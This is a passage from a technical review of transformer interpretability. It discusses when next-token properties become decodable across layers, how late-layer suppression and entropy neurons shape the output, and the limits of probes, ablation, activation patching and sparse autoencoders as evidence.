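The advantage of groups is weak evidence for that, because a probe that reads several neurons can always ignore all but the best one. The evidence would be stronger if 32 prediction neurons beat 32 other neurons from the same layers. The comparison with the model is also uneven. The probe chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, while the model is counted as correct only if its top token, out of about 50,000, is correct. A fairer test would add up the model's probabilities for all tokens ending in "-ing" and check whether the total exceeds one half.

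### Matching the difficulty

The same problem affects most claims that abstract properties of the next token appear in earlier layers than the token itself. A token determines its class, so a probe that predicts the right token at 40% of positions can also be used to predict the right class at 40% or more, in any layer of any model. With equally good probes, accuracy for the token can therefore never be higher than accuracy for its class at any depth.

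Suppose there are 16 equally likely tokens in four classes of four.

| What the vector contains | Class accuracy | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 25% | 6% |
| The exact token at half of positions, nothing at the others | 62.5% | 53% |
| The class at every position, nothing more | 100% | 25% |

The class is easier to read than the token in all three rows, but only the last describes a model that has settled the class and not the token. To tell the cases apart, we can split the information that a vector $h$ provides about the next token $W$ into a part about its class $C$ and a part about which member of the class it is:

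$$I(h; W) = I(h; C) + I(h; W \mid C)$$

We then divide each part by its maximum, which is $H(C)$ for the first and $H(W \mid C)$ for the second. Both are two bits here. In the second row the vector supplies half of each part, and in the last row it supplies all of the first and none of the second. A simpler method is to use only questions with two possible answers. One set is about whether the next token is a noun or a verb, and the other is about which of two equally common nouns it is. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both sets.

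Without such a correction, even two probes for the same property can be hard to compare. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), researchers trained probes to predict neighbouring tokens, including the next one, from each layer of two models. The probes chose among 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 128,000 for Llama 3 8B.

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) shows how the problem arises in practice. A diffusion language model starts with many tokens masked and fills them in over repeated passes. Lu trained probes on the final layer of one such model, LLaDA 8B, at each of 32 passes, so the results show changes across denoising steps, not across layers.

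| Property of the masked token | Accuracy at the first step | Accuracy at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad category of meaning | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

The token probe had 3,428 possible answers on average, and a third of the correct ones never occurred in its training data, so it could not get them right. Lu therefore treats the gap as a ranking rather than a measured distance, but still concludes that the model recovers coarse labels earlier. The table doesn't support "earlier", because all three figures rose by 2.1 to 2.5 points and the increase for part of speech was smaller than the variation between runs.

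The order in which predictions settle across denoising steps is also a poor guide to the order across layers. In Lu's runs, predictions for numbers, nouns and verbs became final sooner than those for function words and punctuation, while Gupta and colleagues found that function words settle first across layers. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 Small learns how a class of words behaves before it learns how individual words do. This order of learning during training isn't evidence of the order in which the finished model computes the two.

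### Part of speech and language by layer

Most probes for part of speech test the current token, which is much easier than testing the coming one. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) read the current token's part of speech from layer 30 of Llama 3 8B with 92% accuracy in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, but the token embedding alone gave 88%. Gupta and colleagues' results for different parts of speech concern the predicted token, but they show when the token itself reached the top of the ranking, not when its part of speech became readable.

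Grammar may matter more for predicting some tokens than others, though the evidence is indirect. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compared GPT-2's vectors when it names a word's part of speech with its vectors when it predicts ordinary text. The two were more alike before closing brackets and the ends of sentences than before tokens in general. Before articles and prepositions, they were no more alike than average. The study did not compare the vectors layer by layer.

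Probes for language have the same ambiguity, because they may detect the language of the text so far or that of the token to come. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the token vectors of whole sentences in Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closest to the average for their own language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes in *CLaS-Bench* (2026) passed 99% only from layer 14 of 32 onwards, and the paper concludes that information about language is concentrated in later layers. But the next token is usually in the same language as the text so far, so neither result shows when a model settles the language of its output.

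In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) asked three models to translate a word into a given language. At each layer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer in that language, and did the same for other languages. The total for the target language rose only in later layers. In Llama 2 7B, the English word for the answer kept a fairly high probability even when the task involved no English. The target-language total rose earlier in Apertus 8B, which is more multilingual.

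If that reading of Llama 2 is right, the model partly determines the answer's meaning before its language, even though there are far fewer languages than meanings. Coarse properties would then not always come first. However, the result depends on the method. On open-ended text, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than the tuned lens did, and a probe based on where the vectors lie, rather than on decoded words, also favoured the language of the task.

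Some late features control the language of the next token. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), researchers set the late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another, using strengths measured on translated prompts. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking. Like the "say a capital" feature, these features act on a large class of tokens but don't determine which token in that class the model predicts.

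### A vowel sound before the word

To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs information about the first sound of the next word. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this information in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They trained a classifier on the embeddings of words such as "apple" and "banana", whose spelling matches their sound, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". Across the three models, it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly. When they removed the direction it had found, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the distinction seems to lie along a single direction.

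The models also use this direction. Kim and Lee invented tokens with random embeddings that resembled real ones, then varied only the amount of the vowel direction in them. They put each token into a Chinese sentence for the models to translate. As the amount increased, the models went from preferring "a" to preferring "an".

For ordinary text, Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the vector used to predict the article ("a" or "an") to the final vector at the next position, which is used to predict the word after it. In late layers, the map's top five tokens included the actual word up to about 90% of the time. They used only examples in which the model had predicted both the article and the word correctly. They then used the map to translate the vowel direction back to the earlier position and set its strength there to the value typical of the other article. In the best layers, this switched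 the model's choice of article in 84–90% of cases.

Kim and Lee conclude that the model predicts a particular word and derives its sound from that prediction. If so, the model would determine the token's identity before this abstract property, the reverse of the usual order. Their results are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it, because the map can learn which words usually follow a given context, as a tuned lens can. The prediction and the vowel direction could also form in parallel.

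### Abstract features and lists of tokens

Suppose a lens shows "Paris", "Rome" and "Austin" for some direction. The model may have a general feature for capitals, which later layers use as such. Or the direction may be little more than the sum of these cities' unembedding vectors:

$$d = u_{\text{Paris}} + u_{\text{Rome}} + u_{\text{Austin}}$$

Both kinds of feature would put these cities at the top, so we can't tell from the list which one we have. We need to test capitals that are not on it. A true capital feature should also promote Nairobi or Lima, and removing it should harm the model's handling of capitals chosen independently of the feature. This test is imperfect because the names of capitals occur in similar texts and have similar vectors anyway. A better test includes cases where similarity would give the wrong answer. For example, someone judging by spelling would wrongly group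 "hour" with words that begin with a consonant sound.

Kim and Lee's experiment passes that test, but the right answers on exceptions such as "hour" don't show that the model worked out how the word sounds. A model can learn directly from text that "an" comes before "hour", and it could memorise each word's place along the direction. The invented tokens show that later layers still follow a general rule, treating any token with enough of the direction as one that takes "an". This rule may be narrower than "begins with a vowel sound", because changing the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects when the researchers asked the models outright whether an invented word began with a vowel or a consonant.

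Small word classes are especially likely to be represented as lists of individual words. Bondielli and colleagues found that a few SAE features were enough to cover most determiners or conjunctions, while nouns and verbs needed larger groups. They point out that features for individual words could cover a small class without any feature for the class itself. As a control, they gave each word a random part of speech and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 54%, compared with 88% for the real labels. The difference suggests that the features contain more than word identity, but 54% is too high to fit the researchers' claim that word identity plays a minor role.

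An abstract feature should also do more than raise token scores. If a model places a city in a country and the country on a continent, then editing the country should change the continent too. There would be no reason to expect this if the feature were only a list of similar tokens. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, made edits of this kind in four models, with locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Changing only an item's immediate parent could change predictions about its higher ancestors to match, though how well this worked varied between models and subjects.

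"Say a capital" has passed part of this test, because it worked with "California" as well as "Texas" and so isn't just a feature for Austin. To show that it covers capitals in general, one would have to find the features using some countries and states, then suppress them on others. The "-ing" neurons would need a similar test on verbs the probe wasn't trained on.

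## How the last layers settle on one token

A feature such as "say a capital" can raise the scores of both Austin and Paris, but the model must output a separate score for every token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readings shift from showing lasting abstract content to showing the next token at a relative depth of about 92.

### From "orange" to "edly"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates the change with a copying task. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". In the middle layers, the top tokens included "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the lens showed "edly", the next token of the sentence. When they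 asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and then to "edly".

The example doesn't show when the model worked out "edly". Since the model was copying, an attention head could have brought "edly" to this position many layers earlier, while "orange" still ranked above it.

The researchers also compared the layers using statistics from many texts.

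| Measure | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions | Highest | Falls back towards chance |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest (kurtosis of the scores) | High | Falls |
| Share of dimensions that the lens's directions use | High | Rises again slightly |

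The fall in kurtosis is compatible with predictions generally becoming more confident towards the output, because kurtosis doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score makes the softmax probabilities more extreme but leaves kurtosis unchanged.

Part of the change comes from the lens itself. The final vector affects only the prediction at its own position, so at the last layer the averaged Jacobian is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the lens must agree with the model's output. A few layers earlier, a change in the vector can reach later positions only through the few remaining attention layers, so the lens mostly measures effects on the current prediction. The statistics still show how late and how steeply the agreement rises. Lasting content is also less useful at this depth, since few heads are left to read it.

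The boundary is approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart, and note that this makes the change look sharper than it is. In some models the change was more gradual.

### Lowering the rivals

A model can make one token more likely by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other tokens. Suppression neurons lower scores, and the negative skew of their effects distinguishes them from prediction neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes one that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis.

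Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons become less common in roughly the last 10% of layers, while suppression neurons increase sharply and outnumber them. In the best-performing Phi models, suppression neurons made up nearly 25% of a layer and prediction neurons nearly 15%. The logit lens's prediction kept approaching the model's final one in these layers, sometimes faster than in earlier layers.

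Suppose that four tokens could follow "She unlocked the", and that suppression neurons lower the scores of "gate" and "phone" by 2 each.

| | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 3 | 56% | 3 | 87% |
| gate | 2 | 21% | 0 | 4% |
| phone | 2 | 21% | 0 | 4% |
| dog | 0 | 3% | 0 | 4% |

The probability of "door" rises from 56% to 87%, although its score hasn't changed. Lowering the score of "dog" by 2 instead would have raised "door" only to 57%, because "dog" had little probability to lose. Suppression sharpens a prediction only when it lowers strong rivals. If the neurons had lowered the score of "door" by 2, "gate" and "phone" would have tied at 40% each.

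To test whether late layers sharpen predictions, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating blocks in the second half of a model consistently made its predictions more concentrated, and repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks. This fits their account but doesn't show that suppression neurons caused the effect, because repeating a layer also adds the output of its prediction neurons a second time, and five layers make up about a fifth of a 24-layer model. A more direct test would be to remove only the suppression neurons and check whether the probabilities spread out.

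The classification also works better for some model designs than for others. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, a neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron whose weights point away from a token can lower that token's score but hardly raise it. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which multiply two signals together and can have large negative activations, so the same neuron can lower the scores of a group of tokens in one text and raise them in another. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* reports that prediction and suppression neurons tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo 7B too, but their weights alone don't show whether they act as prediction or suppression neurons in a given text.

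Some late neurons divide nearly the whole vocabulary into two groups. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes these partition neurons, including one that raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't. Such a neuron could help determine whether the model finishes a word, as with "edly", or starts a new one.

### Neurons that change only the confidence

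A few neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the choice of token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for them by measuring how much a neuron's direct effect varies over the vocabulary:

$$\text{LogitVar} = \text{Var}_w\left(\frac{u_w \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\|u_w\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

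If the variance is close to zero, the neuron shifts all the logits by similar amounts, which barely affects the probabilities. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron with large weights and low variance is probably useful in another way. Researchers call these entropy neurons because they change the prediction's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across tokens.

The entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the vector's 768 dimensions (in a suitable set of coordinates) to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. This makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number, and all the logits shrink.

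In a toy model with RMSNorm, the unembedding vectors are (2, 2, 0) for "door" and (6, 0, 0) for "dog". The unembedding ignores the third entry of the residual stream, and an entropy neuron adds 6 to that entry.

| | Vector | Divisor | Logit of "door" | Logit of "dog" | Probability of "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (1, 5, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| With the neuron | (1, 5, 7) | 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 77% |

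The ranking of the tokens stays the same and only the confidence falls. Direct logit attribution would attribute no effect to this neuron, because it treats the divisor as a constant.

To check that entropy neurons act through the divisor, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held constant. In GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor constant made the change in loss much smaller for six entropy neurons, but made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. In Llama 2 7B, removing entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the top token.

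Entropy neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. When a text repeated an earlier passage, induction heads made the model confident about the next token, and entropy neurons reduced that confidence. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the model lowers its confidence in one from 99.9% to 99%. The loss rises by 0.009 if that token is right and falls by 2.3 if it is wrong, so the change lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 0.4% of the time.

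Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information about the next token. In Pythia 410M, more uncertain predictions were closer to those frequencies.

Later work supports the mechanism but also limits what it explains. Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor in GPT-2 Medium with a constant and fine-tuned the model to work without it. Fixing the three main entropy neurons at their average activations increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the fine-tuned one. The second result follows from the algebra, since a neuron that acts only through the divisor can't affect the output once the divisor is constant.

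The new model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this overconfidence. The same procedure produced a version of GPT-2 XL that did about as well as the original on nearly all samples from one mixed dataset, but a tiny number of apparently very overconfident predictions raised its average loss from 2.4 to 130.

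Chat models often differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the ten strongest candidates for entropy neurons before and after post-training. The two sets largely overlapped and had very similar weights, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because earlier layers could activate the same neurons more or less strongly after post-training.

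*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this adjustment of probabilities from how a model arrives at the confidence level it states in words. The transformer's design supports the distinction because no attention head reads the output of the last MLP layer. An entropy neuron in that layer can therefore affect a later statement such as "I am 90% sure" only through the token the model picks.

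### A vector that keeps getting longer

The residual vector also gets longer throughout the model. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) found roughly exponential growth in a range of models. In GPT-2 XL, the vector's length increased by an average of about 4.5% per layer, which makes it about eight times as long after 48 layers. The first token of a text is an exception. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at a single early layer.

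The post's preferred explanation is that a layer can drown out old content more easily than it can erase it. To erase a feature, a layer has to add exactly the opposite amount, but it only reads a rescaled copy of the vector. Three units of a feature in a vector divided by 1 look the same as six units in a vector divided by 2. If the layer subtracts three units, it erases the feature in the first case but only half of it in the second. Drowning out a feature doesn't require an exact amount, because each new contribution only has to be slightly larger than the last.

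This explanation for the growth is plausible, though the post offers it as a guess. Models can also cancel old content, as the neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights suggest. In the "crookedly" example, the late layers might have removed "orange", or left it in place and added much more "edly", and a list of top tokens would look the same in both cases.

The growth also affects claims about which layer contributed most. Suppose a vector starts with a length of 100 and grows by 4.5% in each of 48 layers, and the first and last layers each add an update equal to 5% of the vector's length at that point.

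| | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector before the update | 100 | 792 |
| Length of the update | 5 | 40 |
| Update as a share of the final length | 0.6% | 4.8% |

If both updates are equally aligned with "door", direct logit attribution assigns the last layer a contribution eight times as large as the first layer's. But 47 later layers could read the first layer's update, which made up 5% of the vector when the second layer received it, whereas no layer could read the last layer's update. A large direct contribution therefore shows that a layer wrote much of the final score, but the information behind that score may have come from much earlier.

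Raw lengths can mislead in the same way. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs get longer towards the end of all 16 models they studied, and took this as a sign that those layers contribute more. But some of the increase may only match the growth of the vector the outputs are added to, and some may lie in directions that the unembedding ignores, as with entropy neurons. Dividing each output's length by the length of that vector would be more informative, as would removing the output and rerunning the remaining layers.

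However, steady growth probably can't explain all of the increase in update length near the output. At 4.5% per layer, updates would become only about 30% longer over six layers, but Lombardo and colleagues saw them grow up to tenfold in the last phase of the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models.

### What "late" should mean

Researchers use "late layers" for anything from the last third of a model to the last two or three layers. Abstract properties of the next token are probably clearest before the final few layers, because a feature such as "say a capital" has to act before the single-token features it activates. The final few layers mostly turn this information into scores for particular tokens, but they can also finish a calculation. In the arithmetic example with Opus 4.5, changing the final answer worked only near the end of the model.

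The J-lens gives only indirect support for this, because the abstract content it finds is mostly about topics and intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the lens's top tokens anywhere in the passage. "Adjective" appeared only when they asked for the part of speech. The same happened with "past" when they tested the tense of a verb. The model clearly used these properties, so it must represent them in a form that the lens doesn't show. The attribution graph for Austin and the multiple-choice tests of Gupta and colleagues are therefore better evidence about what kind of token comes next.

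The abstract information also doesn't have to disappear in the last layers, because a probe that can decode the next token can also decode its class.

The evidence also comes from different models.

| Finding | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| J-lens readings switch to the next token | Claude Sonnet 4.5; more gradually in some models |
| A trained lens's directions turn towards the unembedding | Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 |
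| Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi |
| Entropy neurons in the last layer | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi 2, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B |

A late change towards specific tokens therefore seems common, but no model family appears in every row. We don't know whether Claude has more suppression neurons after a relative depth of 92, or whether J-lens readings in GPT-2 change where its suppression neurons predominate. Qwen2.5's last phase doesn't grow in deeper models, so "the last few layers" describes it more accurately than any fixed percentage.

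## What probes, interventions and feature dictionaries can establish

Some disagreements between studies come from their methods rather than the models they examine. In Choe and colleagues' work on Qwen models, for instance, ablation suggested that attention layers store facts, while patching suggested that MLP layers do. Each method can support only some conclusions about how information builds up across layers.

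### Probes and control tasks

If a probe predicts a property from the vectors at layer 10 with high accuracy, those vectors contain information about the property in a form simple enough for the probe to use. This doesn't show that the model computed the property for any purpose, or that a later layer reads it.

Some of the accuracy may also come from the probe's own training. A probe for part of speech that has seen "door" many times can learn that vectors for "door" belong with the nouns, even if those vectors contain nothing except the word's identity. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "door" might always be in class 3 and "dog" in class 1, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. It can succeed only by memorising words. The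 difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

In ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer, probes predicted part of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. A plot of probe accuracy by layer can therefore peak at the wrong layer. Bondielli and colleagues used a control task of this kind when they tested their probe on random parts of speech, and its selectivity was 34 points.

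A control task also helps with the problem that a token's class is never harder to decode than the token itself. In the earlier example of 16 equally likely tokens in four classes, the control is a second probe trained on four arbitrary groups, each with one token from every class.

| What the vector contains | Accuracy on real classes | Accuracy on arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|
| The exact token at half of positions, nothing at the others | 62.5% | 62.5% |
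| The class at every position, nothing more | 100% | 25% |

The real class has an advantage over an arbitrary group only in the second row. The comparison is fair only if the probe has enough training data to learn the arbitrary groups.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the property and seeing whether the model's predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors of BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it affected BERT's predictions. The language-swapping experiments described earlier showed the same mismatch within a single model.

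### Ablation and self-repair

If the output changes when researchers remove a component, something downstream depended on it. The size of the change is harder to interpret because it can understate or overstate how much the component normally contributes.

The measured effect of ablating a component can understate its importance because later components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The most important heads for this task are a few late ones that copy "Mary" to the final position. When these heads were ablated, the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then started to copy the name.

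The final normalisation also compensates. In the toy model from the first section, deleting the attention output should have reduced the gap between "door" and "dog" from 2 to 0.33, but the new divisor brought it back up to 0.77. If $D$ is the loss with everything later held fixed and $T$ the loss when later parts can respond, the repaired share is

$$\frac{D - T}{D} = \frac{1.67 - 1.23}{1.67} \approx 26\%$$

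Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that changes in the divisor could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect in real models. Self-repair as a whole was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and overcorrected on some of them. The best available remedy is to measure both $D$ and $T$, because their difference shows how much the rest of the model made up for the damage.

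Ablation overstates a component's importance when it gives the later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. Suppose a component adds (5, 0) to the vector in every text, plus a small part that varies. The constant (5, 0) carries no information about the text, but the later layers were trained with it present. Setting the component's output to zero removes this constant along with the varying part, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the constant and removes only what varies.

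A component's average output can also be unnatural. If the component writes either 4 or −4, its average could be 0, a value it never writes. Researchers can instead insert the component's output from another text, chosen at random. In Lad and colleagues' experiments, every model collapsed when its first layer was removed. Unfamiliar vectors may have caused the collapse, so it doesn't tell us how much information about the particular text that layer adds.

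### Patching and dormant pathways

When a patch changes the answer, the copied vector must contain information that distinguishes the two prompts, in a form the remaining layers can use. Repeating the patch at every layer shows the depth at which the rest of the model no longer depends on that position for this information. Researchers used this method to find that swapping "Russia" for "Japan" stops working at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

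The result of patching depends on the pair of prompts. "Paris is in" and "Rome is in" both call for a country, so any component that determines the kind of answer does the same thing in both runs, and patching between them can't reveal it. Patching between "Paris is in" and "Paris is a" could reveal it, but would miss the components that identify the city. Showing that the model determines the kind of answer before it identifies the city, or the reverse, requires both kinds of pair.

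*How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the result of a patch also depends on which run receives it. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, copying one head's output from an intact run into a damaged run restores the answer, but copying it in the other direction changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Testing only one direction can therefore make a redundant component look essential, or an essential one look useless.

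A patch that changes only one direction can go wrong in a subtler way. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). It can arise even in a vector with two entries. The first is 1 for "France" and −1 for "Japan", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary text, but a later layer would respond to a nonzero value. We patch from a "France" run into a "Japan" run.

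| What we copy | Resulting vector | What the later layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along the diagonal (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect. It takes information from the unused entry and delivers it through a normally dormant pathway, so it wrongly appears to show where the model stores the country. Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this in the task with Mary and John and in factual recall. The table suggests checking a direction by also patching the whole vector and the separate parts. If the direction works but those patches don't, it is suspect. Swaps of J-lens directions need the same check, since they also edit only a small part of the vector.

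### What a dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a vector is only approximate. With $f$ for the feature strengths, $\hat{h}$ for the reconstruction and $e$ for the error, and in the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, slightly adapted:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad h = \hat{h} + e$$

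The function $\sigma$ sets weak readings to zero. When researchers steer or ablate a feature, they usually change $f$ and add the original $e$ back, so that the poor reconstruction doesn't also degrade the model's output. Any information in $e$ therefore stays in the vector, but the analysis doesn't cover it.

The information an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal to a model's predictions. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's real vectors with the reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

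The share of variance that a dictionary explains is a poor guide to what it misses. A dictionary could explain most of the variance and still miss something like the J-space component, which was a small part of a concept's representation but accounted for most of the concept's effect on the answer. It is more informative to run the model on the dictionary's reconstructions, as Gao and colleagues did, and to report how much worse its predictions become.

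Finding a feature in a dictionary is better evidence about what a layer contains than not finding one. If suppressing an active "Texas" feature changes the model's answer, this shows that the layer contains something about Texas. If the dictionary has no such feature, the information may still be in the dictionary's reconstruction error, or may have been split among other features when the dictionary was trained.

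### One dictionary for many layers

This is a serious problem for claims about accumulation, because researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. Feature 500 at layer 10 has no particular relation to feature 500 at layer 11. The layer 10 dictionary might have one feature for capitals, while the layer 11 dictionary has separate features for European, Asian and American capitals. When a feature seems to appear at layer 11, the model may have computed something new there, or the layer 11 dictionary may have a feature that the layer 10 dictionary lacks.

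Anthropic researchers proposed crosscoders as a solution in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is one dictionary for many layers. It reads the vectors from all of them to get a single list of feature strengths, then reconstructs each layer from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{\,l} h_l + b\Big) \qquad \hat{h}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l} f + c_l$$

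ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has one strength but a separate output vector for every layer. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at that layer, and its direction can change between layers. A feature that persists from layer 10 to layer 30 is counted once instead of 21 times. But the strength depends on all the layers together, so it doesn't show which layer computed the feature.

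Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This keeps the layers in order but can hide steps. If ten MLP layers in a row each strengthen "Texas" a little, the transcoder may represent all ten additions with one feature in the first of those layers.

Two groups argued in November 2026 that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Neurons are the model's own units, so using them requires no reconstruction and leaves no error in the MLP output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes them as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds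 "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password cracker, but an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This fits the additive design and the long, stable middle phase that Lombardo and colleagues saw, though the failures of the logit lens might suggest more drift.

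Analyzing neurons still leaves some difficulties. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They also read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, so their labels miss some of what it misses. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and a list of MLP neurons omits what they write.

### Large scores, small effects

To find the features behind a behaviour, researchers usually pick those whose activity correlates with it in ordinary text. They then steer or ablate these features, assuming that a strong correlation means a strong effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) tested this assumption on four models and eleven tasks.

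Gemma 2 9B, for example, gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked feature for the task to zero hardly changed this probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, but the overall results support the same conclusion.

They compare two numbers for each feature. One is the slope of a simple probe, which predicts the log-probability of the answer from the feature's reading at the last token. The other is the average effect of a small edit $\Delta$ to the vectors $H$, which they get from the gradient of the model's output $F$:

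$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^T \, \nabla F(H)\right]$$

A probe's estimate of a feature's effect includes the effects of everything that usually changes with that feature, so it can differ completely from the effect of changing the feature alone. Suppose two entries of a vector are always equal, and the model reads only the second. A probe on the first entry will show the output rising by one for each unit increase in that entry, because the second entry rises with it. But if we change only the first entry, the output stays the same.

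| Model | Effect of a small edit, as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Sign of ablation effect: gradient correct | Sign of ablation effect: probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's slope was typically 20 to 35 times as large as the effect. The last column looks worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected features whose removal had one, mostly because those features were never active at the last token, the only token the probe uses. Some of the remaining predictions had the opposite sign to the actual effect, but the column doesn't show that most did.

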